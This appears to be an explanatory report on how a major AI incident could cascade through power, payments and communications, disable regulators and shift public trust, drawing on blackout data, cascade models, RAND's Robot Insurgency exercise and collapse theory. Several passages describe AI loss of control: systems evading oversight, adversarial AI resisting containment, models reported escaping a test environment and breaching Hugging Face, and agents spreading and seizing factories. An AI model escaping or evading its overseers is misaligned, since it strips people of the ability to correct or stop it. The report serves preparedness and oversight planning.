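# How a large AI disaster could break institutions, remove regulators and change public trust

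## What the scenario assumes

In a large AI disaster, an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, or helps people cause it, on a scale that a country's ordinary emergency arrangements cannot handle. In the worst version, the disaster also disables the institutions that govern AI or makes the public lose confidence in them. Electricity, payments or communications fail for weeks. The agencies that would investigate lose their staff, offices or legal authority. The government struggles to restore order, and people change their minds about whom to trust. Eventually somebody writes new rules, possibly different people from those who wrote the old ones.

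No AI incident has yet done this. The evidence comes from disasters in other fields, from exercises and models, and from the smaller AI incidents of 2026. It supports some steps of the scenario much better than others.

### The terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or contributes to it, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a similar definition, which covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event a "hazard" if the harm is only plausible. These definitions are broad enough that the OECD's monitor of news reports picks up between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.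 The OECD calls the most severe events "AI disasters". techUK, a British trade association, reports the OECD's definition of the term as a serious incident that may exceed a society's capacity to cope.

Transformative AI is AI that could change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set out this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His colleague Muehlhauser later reported, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The term refers to the size of AI's effect, not to how a system works or how intelligent it is. The disaster scenario does not strictly require transformative AI, since a much narrower system could wreck a payments network. But the more of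 the economy that runs on AI, the more services a single failure can affect.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for it: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system evades or disables oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A disaster can also begin with a malfunction or a human attacker, and the cause affects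 recovery. Police can arrest an attacker, but after a loss of control, the cause of the disaster may still be active while people try to repair the damage.

An oversight body is any outside organisation that checks a developer's technology. The term covers regulators, international agencies, independent evaluators and the AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and usually cannot issue binding rules. A country that lost one of these institutes would lose expertise, and if it lost a regulator it would also lose the power to give orders. Institutional trust is people's expectation that an institution is competent, honest and acts in their interest. People can lose this trust in an institution that still works well, or keep it in one that no longer functions.

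### Disasters, catastrophes and collapse

Most emergency plans assume that the emergency services survive. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli thought this assumption hid a difference in kind between disasters and catastrophes. A disaster hits part of a community and the rest responds, but a catastrophe also disables most of the local bodies that would normally respond. He explained the difference in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council written after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

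Housing losses show the difference in scale between a major disaster and a catastrophe. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, so people had nowhere nearby to go. Hurricane Andrew wrecked police, fire and medical buildings in southern Florida, and the 2004 tsunami killed practically all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns. Neighbouring communities cannot help either, because a catastrophe tends to hit a whole region. The small coastal cities of Mississippi would normally have turned to New Orleans for help after a hurricane, but Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans as well.

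Quarantelli listed further differences. Nearly all everyday functions stop at once, national media replace local media and spread more rumours, and top politicians have to do more than visit. He thought that organisations deteriorate much more than individuals do. Organisations assess the situation more slowly, exchange poorer information and struggle to coordinate. Citizens still seldom panic, and neighbours help one another.

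Applying this to AI takes some care, because Quarantelli's cases involve physical destruction and an AI incident might leave buildings intact and officials alive. It could, however, hit the same software in many places, so that the equivalent of a neighbouring town, such as another agency or country, fails at the same time. It is unclear whether that would produce a catastrophe in his sense, since restoring a system from backups can be much faster than rebuilding a hospital. He also set aside deliberate attacks, so his cases do not cover AI misuse. He knew of no researcher who had worked out whether some of those attacks might count as catastrophes.

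Social collapse is a fast, large and lasting loss of a society's institutions and of the services that depend on them. The standard starting point is the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or been developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. This excludes the Carolingian Empire, which Tainter considered a failed attempt to build an empire. "Rapid" means no more than a few decades. Tainter called slower or milder losses weakness and decline.

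Complexity here covers specialised occupations, social ranks, central control, the flow of information between a centre and its edges, and the size of the territory under one government. It also covers behavioural control, and Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, gives the rule of law as an example. Tainter's explanation of why societies lose complexity is based on diminishing returns, and one can accept either the definition or this explanation without the other.

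Researchers at the University of British Columbia argue in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that Tainter's definition does not capture what is bad about collapse. They point out that it would include the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people would celebrate. They define collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet basic needs. Tainter also considered services. A passage from his book, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Collapse*, describes the structure that provides services to the population losing capability or disappearing. Under either definition, a terrible year would not be enough to count as a collapse, but the two definitions differ in the cases that matter for AI. A country could lose its regulators and still feed everyone, which would be a loss of complexity with basic needs still met.

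### The chain and its probability

The scenario assumes a chain of events that begins when an AI incident stops essential services for a long time. Regulators then stop working, and the government fails to restore order and oversight. After that, public trust in governments, experts and AI itself rises or falls. Finally, someone rebuilds the rules.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace similar chains of events to much worse outcomes. They insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. If an AI agent breaks into a grid operator's network, that is evidence about the risk to services, but not about whether a regulator can keep working from a borrowed office with a satellite phone.

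The probability of the full chain is a product of conditional probabilities, each of them the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. Let S be a long loss of essential services, R the loss of the regulators, and F a failure to restore oversight within a year. Then, given a major AI incident,

P(S and R and F) = P(S) × P(R given S) × P(F given S and R).

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the chance of a long loss of services after a major incident is 0.1, the chance of losing the regulators if that happens is 0.3, and the chance of failing to restore oversight within a year if both happen is 0.2. The chance of all three is then 0.006, or about one major incident in 170. The yearly risk is this figure multiplied by the yearly chance of a major incident, which depends on how "major" is defined. Under a stricter definition, major incidents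 are rarer but more likely to be followed by a long loss of services.

Rebuilding and changes in public trust are not factors in the product, because most disasters lead to both in some form. The interesting question is what direction each takes.

If the chance of a long loss of services is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the result triples to 1.8%. If the government is better prepared and the chance of failing to restore oversight is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the result drops to 0.15%. Halving the probability of any one link halves the total, so the choice of which link to work on first has to depend on cost and feasibility. But errors in the same direction compound. Someone who estimates all three probabilities at half their true values will report 0.6% when the true figure is 4.8%.

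The easiest way to make that kind of error is to treat the links as independent and use rates from normal times. Suppose regulators suffer a long shutdown in one year out of a hundred, and a government fails to reopen a closed regulator within a year in two cases out of a hundred. The product is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.002%, which is 300 times lower than the earlier figure. But those rates describe years without a large outage, and the outage that closes the hospitals may also close the regulator. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. Sienicki and Sienicki expect failures to be correlated in this way where essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines.

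A shared cause also changes what is worth fixing. With the same invented numbers, suppose that a quarter of long outages also take down the national communications network. The regulator fails in 90% of those outages and 10% of the others, which still averages 30%. Suppose also that, once the regulator has failed, oversight stays down for a year in 25% of the cases with a communications failure and 5% of the others. Three quarters of the regulator's failures come from the communications cases, so the average is still 20%, and the chance of the whole sequence is still 0.6%. If a backup network kept communications running through every outage, the chance of losing the regulator would fall to 10%, the chance of oversight then staying down for a year would fall to 5%, and the chance of the whole sequence would fall to 0.05%. A planner who assumed that the chance of oversight staying down would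 remain at 20% would expect a total of 0.2%, and would therefore undervalue the backup network.

Dependence can also help a country. A long blackout focuses money and political attention on recovery, so a government may reopen a regulator faster after a disaster than after a budget dispute.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

Scenario analysis means writing out a chain of events like this one in detail and asking what each participant would do at each step. It is good at finding gaps in plans and unnoticed dependencies, such as two agencies that count on the same backup site, or an emergency power that requires a meeting nobody can attend. Exercises such as the one run by the research organisation RAND expose such problems by making players decide who does what. The scenario only has to be possible to be useful in this way.

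The scenario's likelihood is a separate question, and a vivid story can mislead readers about it. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable, because its probability is multiplied by another number below one. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

Scenario writers also choose which human reactions to include. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that recent scenarios of slow AI harm extrapolate current trends and include the feedback that makes matters worse, but leave out the people who would organise, resist or change course. The chain above has the same weakness, since every step before the last two makes matters worse. But human reactions can also do harm, as in one of Jedlička's examples, the bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it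 fail. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives. He uses historical analogies as illustrations and does not measure how often societies correct course, so his critique widens the range of possible futures without showing which are more likely.

### Slow loss of influence, and disorder without a decisive failure

The scenario begins with a sudden event, but some of the most discussed AI scenarios develop without one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a single overwhelming event determines the outcome, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

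*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow path in detail. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. If AI replaces that work, the second reason disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Companies that gain from the change use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for citizens to use the state to protect themselves. Ministries and regulators could all stay open and keep providing services throughout, so no closure or interruption would reveal the loss.

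Jedlička doubts that societies would slide so far without serious opposition. Asked whether people would notice and coordinate, Kulveit and colleagues answer "not necessarily", which means that resistance could fail but doesn't indicate how often it would. The slow path can also make the sudden one more likely. Years of declining expertise and trust would raise the conditional probabilities in the chain, so an incident that a healthy state could absorb might disable a weakened one.

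In a personal essay, *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research imagines a period of six months to three years in which at least one country moves from transformative AI to AI far beyond human ability. At least three developers are within six months of one another, and competition keeps them from slowing down. Several dangers become serious at about the same time: war between states, misuse by a single actor, a company or country with overwhelming power, and AI systems that nobody controls. Everyone acts under time pressure and in ways that are plausible given their incentives. Eventually one of the dangers produces an irreversible catastrophe, but nobody can say in advance which one it will be. Hobbhahn compares the period to Cold War tension combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

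Hobbhahn presents this as his median scenario for catastrophe, not as the future he thinks most likely, and he finds it unsatisfying because it gives little guidance on what to work on. It is also hard to test, since almost any bad outcome would fit it. Still, it shows that the chain is simplified, because the chain starts with one incident in an otherwise calm country. If several crises begin together, regulators are already overstretched when services fail, and governments and companies are blaming one another. Estimates of the later links that assume a single incident would then be too low.

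## How an AI failure could stop essential services

The first link in the chain is a long loss of essential services. Whether a major AI incident causes one depends on what fails first and whether engineers can repair it before the failure spreads. Blackouts and software failures happen often enough to provide fairly good evidence on how failures spread and how engineers repair them. The evidence on how an AI system could start such a failure is weaker, because none has yet stopped a country's services.

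### Starting events

A cyberattack on infrastructure is the best-supported starting event, because attackers already use AI. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by a retired US Army officer in Small Wars Journal, recounts a September 2025 case in which the AI company Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The essay warns that simultaneous attacks on many places would limit the help each could get from other regions. Defenders also use AI, but Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that it is not quite as good at fixing software flaws as it is at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*,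 2026).

Several major AI providers could also fail at the same time. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, warns that this could bring down dependent systems worldwide, from banking to health care to food distribution. Competitors might fail together because they rent computers in the same data centres or run the same faulty software, or because a government orders them all to shut down. The damage would depend on what customers use the models for. A bank might have to close if it used AI to approve payments, but would only slow down if it used AI to draft letters.

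Financial services can fail without any physical damage. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine cascading AI failures that freeze financial markets. A failure of record-keeping could be just as serious. According to the Small Wars Journal essay, Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, worried in 2021 that a cyberattack could stop financial institutions from tracking payments and so trigger a market collapse. A bank that cannot tell which payments have arrived does not know how much money it has, so it has good reason to stop lending to other banks.

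The last starting event is loss of control, which looks less hypothetical since July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, say emergency planners should prepare for it, but found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers, from accidental loss of control, which includes AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene and people depending too much on AI. Engineers can often end an accidental failure by disconnecting the systems from one another, but an adversarial system may try to come back as soon as they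 reconnect it.

### How failure passes between services

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, which AI did not cause, shows in unusual detail how one failure leads to others. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years.

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began with high voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. But many generators in Spain were also helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it up for the rest. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five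 provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a talk to network engineers, reports that trains, metros, lifts, traffic lights and card terminals failed as soon as the power went out, along with any telecommunications equipment that had no battery. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) compared Portugal's mobile operators and found that one with robust backup power had much less disruption, while service collapsed widely at another with little backup.

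Fuel was the weak point of the backup systems. Petrol stations could not pump without electricity, and tankers could not reach the generators that needed refilling because the failed traffic lights had caused huge traffic jams. Some generators ran out of fuel. A small data centre in Madrid kept running on fuel from its employees' cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned. Each of these organisations had a backup plan that assumed roads and petrol stations would be working.

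On 28 April 2025, the day of the blackout in Spain, there were about 55% fewer card payments and cash withdrawals than on a comparable day three weeks earlier (Banco de España, 2025). *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) attributes most of the fall in retail payments to businesses that had no backup and could not sell anything. The central payment systems, which have to meet continuity requirements, kept working. Card spending also fell by 7% in the Balearic Islands, the Canary Islands, Ceuta and Melilla, which still had electricity. *28A* (Carta, 2025) attributes part of this fall to digital services that depend on the mainland.

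Beck Peccoz lists water among the services that continued without interruption, but Bluefield Research's *Spain's Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) mentions interruptions and pressure losses in both cities and rural areas. Both accounts could be right, since utilities differed in their backup power and water already in raised tanks flows without pumps. At least one public water company had little margin and needed a police escort to get a fuel tanker through traffic to its control centre.

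There is less evidence about food than about other essential services. Supermarkets lost less business than most shops during the Iberian blackout, and a day without deliveries does not empty the shelves. A longer outage would disrupt food supplies more, because warehouses need refrigeration, lorries need fuel, and suppliers need working computers to know what to send where. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. This prediction is based on how supply chains work, and the Iberian blackout was too short to test it.

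Failures can also make each other worse. Engineers who cannot phone one another take longer to restore power, and the longer the power is off, the more phones fail. The internet exchange ESpanix owned a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because everyone else's phones had stopped working. One of its members instead sent messages between two sites through the management ports of its routers.

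Larger collections of incidents suggest that cascades like this usually follow a few well-known routes. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) used a database of over 4,500 serious disruptions reported in the news. They found that fewer sectors drive cascades than many models suggest, and found hardly any cases in which services disabled each other. In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) found that cascades are not rare, but mostly involve energy and telecommunications and usually stop quickly. They thought this weakened the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. The Spanish blackout suggests one reason to doubt that conclusion, since payment systems covered by continuity rules did much better than shops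 that weren't. Both studies also predate the economy's reliance on cloud computing and AI, so they can't show whether AI providers will become a third major source of cascades alongside energy and telecommunications.

### A simple model of cascades

A small amount of mathematics shows why it is so important how closely services depend on one another. Suppose that each failed service disables m others on average. One initial failure then leads to m failures in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. For m below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

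1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

If m is 0.5, the expected total is 2. If m is 0.9, the total is 10, and raising m to 0.95 doubles it to 20. An economy that is already tightly connected therefore has much more to lose from one more dependency, such as moving another set of services to the same AI provider.

When m reaches 1, each round has on average as many failures as the one before. Each cascade still dies out eventually, because the number of failures varies by chance and sooner or later a round has none, but rare, enormous cascades make the expected total infinite. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) sets out this condition for power grids. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the sizes at this point as following a power law, so larger cascades become rarer only slowly.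 In the simplest version, cascades of at least 10,000 failures are about a tenth as common as cascades of at least 100. When m is above 1, some cascades grow until there is nothing left to disable. With m at 1.1 and the usual assumption of a Poisson distribution, this happens to about 18% of cascades, and the rest stop by themselves.

Engineers have measured m for power lines. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, studied 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years at a large North American utility, grouping outages less than an hour apart into cascades. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average, so the formula gives a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one. In 84% of the cascades, no further outages followed the initial ones.

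The average combines two very different figures, 0.13 for cascades without bad weather and 0.55 for those with it, which give totals of about 1.1 and 2.2. Dobson and colleagues caution that some of the storm outages may not have caused one another, since a storm can bring down several lines independently. An AI incident would raise the same problem. If an attacker hit twenty services within an hour, the result would look like a fast cascade, but disconnecting the services from one another would not have prevented the failures.

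Failures also spread further when two services depend on each other than when only one depends on the other. Suppose that each power failure disables an average of 0.5 other power facilities and 0.4 telecommunications facilities, while each telecommunications failure disables 0.5 other telecommunications facilities and no power facilities. One power failure then leads to an expected total of 3.6 failures, including the first. If each telecommunications failure also disables 0.4 power facilities, perhaps because grid operators lose contact with their equipment, the expected total rises to 10. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations of a single power grid, which was closer to the critical point when different types of outage could affect one another. Luiijf and colleagues' finding that services hardly ever disable each other is therefore reassuring, at least for the period they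 studied.

The model leaves out repair. In practice, m depends on how long the first failure lasts, because crews may fix it before backup batteries run out. A five-hour power cut disables many mobile masts with batteries, while a ten-minute cut disables almost none. The model accounts for backups only to the extent that they lower the average. It also allows infinite cascades, which are impossible because a country has a finite number of services. It counts every failure equally, although losing a national grid is much worse than losing one warehouse. The model is useful for seeing how a total changes with m, but nobody has measured m for an economy that runs on AI.

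### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Researchers can use exercises to study the human decisions that the model omits. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each session was a two-hour discussion for 10 to 16 players, who did not have to prepare. They acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players across the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

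The designers set the story 12 to 18 months in the future and divided it into two turns. In the first, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and have started taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

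The players' response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. A government could hardly prepare to confront China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have made the right response impossible by the second. The players found some measures that made sense in every case, such as defending critical infrastructure better and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

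All four groups of players wanted to shut down only the dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to switch off some without switching off all. Private companies own and operate most of this equipment, and some manufacturers are abroad, so the government would need arrangements with both before a crisis. The players also had no way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, in part because most of the experts work for private companies. In the second turn, they wanted to counterattack but did not know how.

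The players wanted backups for finance, food and health care, a private channel to the Chinese government, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which would leave officials without a trusted way to coordinate. The players had no detailed plan to follow, and they thought the United States had neither thought one through nor built the capabilities to carry it out.

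RAND's exercise is not a forecast. Its designers wrote the attack, decided that the agents would spread, and emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large. Players could recommend a shutdown, but the exercise did not test whether one would work. The designers also made small changes between runs, and most players already worked on AI or national security. Four groups asked for the same capability, which is decent evidence that real officials would want it too, but the exercise cannot show how often they would need it.

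### When the response does the damage

A shutdown, the measure the players favoured most, would itself stop services. This has already happened on a smaller scale. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline for refined oil products in the United States, and disrupted its accounting and billing. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, which interrupted fuel supplies to the East Coast. According to the Small Wars Journal essay, the company had probably not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

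Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes of severity. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility, such as one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure more widely, for example by interrupting networks or groups of data centres. Class 2 is a large-scale emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity. He thinks a Class 2 shutdown would almost certainly be catastrophic, because the loss of medical care, food and water would probably affect billions of people. He would reserve it for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future.

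Gruetzemacher's rule is that a government should use a class of measure only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would cause. But officials have to decide before they know how bad the incident is. If a shutdown would cause 100 units of damage and prevent 1,000 units if the threat is real, it is worth doing when the chance that the threat is real is above 10%. If better preparation cuts the damage from a shutdown to 50 units, the threshold falls to 5%. Gruetzemacher counts this as a benefit because leaders would be more willing to act in time. However, 19 out of 20 shutdowns ordered at a 5% chance would be responses to false alarms.

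The branching model shows the same trade-off. Containment deliberately switches off some services, but it also cuts connections through which failure spreads. With one initial failure and an m of 0.9, the expected total is 10. If containment disables three more services but lowers m to 0.5, the total is 4/(1 − 0.5), or 8, a modest improvement. If it disables six more, the total is 14, which is worse than doing nothing. These numbers are invented, and officials in a real crisis would not know either value of m.

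The harm grows with every day that networks stay down, but if officials restore them before removing a hostile AI system, they may recreate the original danger. Gruetzemacher therefore wants containment to continue until officials have dealt with the threat. For accidental failures, he prefers automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. These can be reset quickly, so a false alarm does little harm. He thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

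Automatic protection can also fail when an emergency differs from the one it was designed for. On the day of the Iberian blackout, French and Spanish grid operators damped oscillations in the grid. This raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range. When the collapse began, automatic systems in Spain and Portugal cut off customers to save the grid, but according to ENTSO-E, this could not stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. An AI incident would be at least as unfamiliar to the safeguards' designers.

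### Why recent outages did not spread further

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was almost purely a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and prevented them from restarting normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get roughly 99% of its Windows installations back online.

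The crashed computers did not infect others, so the damage was limited to Windows machines that ran CrowdStrike's software and were online during the 78 minutes before the company withdrew its faulty update. Electricity and phone networks mostly kept running, so technicians could travel, call one another and download instructions. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could spread just as quickly. It might be easier to reverse, because the provider runs the model on its own computers and can restore the old version there. But restoring it would not undo any changes the model had already made to customers' records or software.

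The Iberian blackout affected far more people but ended sooner. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, reports that the Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one at 04:00, about 12 and 15.5 hours after the collapse. Beck Peccoz reports that some areas waited up to 18 hours. Card spending was 14% above normal the day after the blackout and 37% above the day after that, so people had only delayed many of their purchases.

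Recovery was easier because the blackout barely affected the rest of the European grid, apart from a brief disturbance in south-western France. Spain could draw on power from France and Morocco to restart its system, while Portugal restarted alone. Hospitals, airports and the main data centres had their own backup power. Traffic at four internet exchange points dropped by 33% to 70% within minutes, but the Internet Society's *When the lights went out* reports that the core of the network kept running. The fuel shortage showed that many of these backups would not have lasted. Another day without power might have caused many more failures, and an AI incident that also disabled the French grid would have left Spain without its most important source of outside help.

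In November 2026, several unrelated organisations had outages within a week. On 11 November, a Microsoft failure interrupted email and other workplace tools around the world. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air traffic authority, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug delayed transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and an outage in United Airlines' own systems delayed its flights. On 17 November, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems, and the NSA's internal network for classified information went offline.

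Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the US government and the companies found no evidence linking these outages to each other or to a cyberattack. Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but nobody has connected that breach to the outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that AI had not caused the problem. The NSA's outage had an indirect connection to AI. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up after this patching.

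If the causes really were separate, that would explain why the outages did not combine into something larger. Each organisation had to repair only its own fault, while electricity, telecommunications and most of its suppliers still worked. The FAA's failure delayed travellers but did not stop card payments, and JPMorgan's customers could wait for a delayed transfer as long as the bank fixed the bug quickly. The patching problem is more worrying, because it gives many organisations the same reason to make hurried changes in the same week. The finding of no common cause is also provisional, because it was made in the first two weeks and came mostly from the organisations that had failed. By comparison, the independent panel on the Iberian blackout took almost 11 months to publish its final report.

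## Whether disasters lead to social collapse

A few hours without flights or email do little to public order. Losing electricity, payments and phones for weeks is more serious, and many people assume it would make a society fall apart. Historians and archaeologists have described how a shock can bring down a state that is already weak. Sociologists who interview disaster survivors have mostly found order and cooperation, although few of the disasters they studied lasted long or affected a whole country.

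### Why a shock might break a complex society

Joseph Tainter attributes collapse to diminishing returns to complexity. Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future?* (2011) summarises his argument. Societies are organisations for solving problems, and they need energy to keep going. Greater complexity takes more resources per person, and eventually each further investment in it brings a smaller return than the last. For example, a state's first tax office may raise many times what it costs to run, while its twentieth collects little that the others missed.

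Falling returns make a society vulnerable to collapse but don't bring it down by themselves. USV's *Joseph Tainter* (2022), an investment firm's review of the book, explains that the society no longer has enough reserves to deal with shocks. Invented numbers show how this can happen while output is still growing. Suppose a society produces 20√c when it spends c on officials, roads and soldiers. If c is 100, it produces 200 and has 100 left over. If c is 225, it produces 300 and has 75 left. If c is 324, it produces 360 but has only 36 left. A drought that destroys 50 of output would ruin the society when it produces the most, although it could have survived the same drought when it was smaller and simpler.

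Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, predicted that diminishing returns to problem solving would also limit modern societies' ability to deal with global change, and he saw more energy as part of the solution. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) turns his idea into a simple model of an economy as a chain of energy stocks, but describes the origins of collapse as an unresolved debate. The theory is also hard to apply to a particular country. Nobody can reliably measure a modern state's return on complexity, so nobody can tell how close the state is to the danger point. AI might even move a state further from that point by making administration cheaper.

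Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on global risk, puts more weight on inequality. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that large societies built on hierarchies, which he calls "Goliaths", are more fragile than they look. Ikenberry (2026), reviewing the book for *Foreign Affairs*, lists the factors Kemp found in past collapses: territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership. Another review, *The people's history of collapse*, adds that democratic participation makes societies more resilient. This is plausible, since people who gain little from a state have little reason to defend or rebuild it.

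Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years and that of the largest states at 155, according to Kirkus Reviews. If the risk of ending were constant, it would be about 0.3% a year for the average state and 0.65% for the largest. But states also end through conquest or merger, so these rates do not show how often disasters destroy them. The historical record is also lopsided. Peace Magazine (2026) reports that Kemp draws on more than 300 states but acknowledges that 99.99% of the people who lived in the millennia he studies are missing from the record. He thinks some of them may have been better off after a collapse, and cites Somalia after its dictatorship fell as a modern example.

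A modern collapse would probably be harder on ordinary people than an ancient one. Most subjects of the Roman Empire farmed, and a farming household could keep feeding itself after the officials had left. A household in Madrid depends on card terminals, refrigerated lorries and pumped water, and the Iberian blackout showed how quickly some of these can stop. But connections to other countries also help, as when Spain used electricity from France and Morocco to restart its grid.

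### Why mass panic is rare

In *Panic*, the sociologist Clarke (2002) reviewed about 50 years of research and concluded that people in disasters rarely trample one another to escape, as crowds do in films. They feel terror, but they seldom act recklessly or harm others to save themselves. They mostly follow the rules of ordinary life, which means helping the people next to them.

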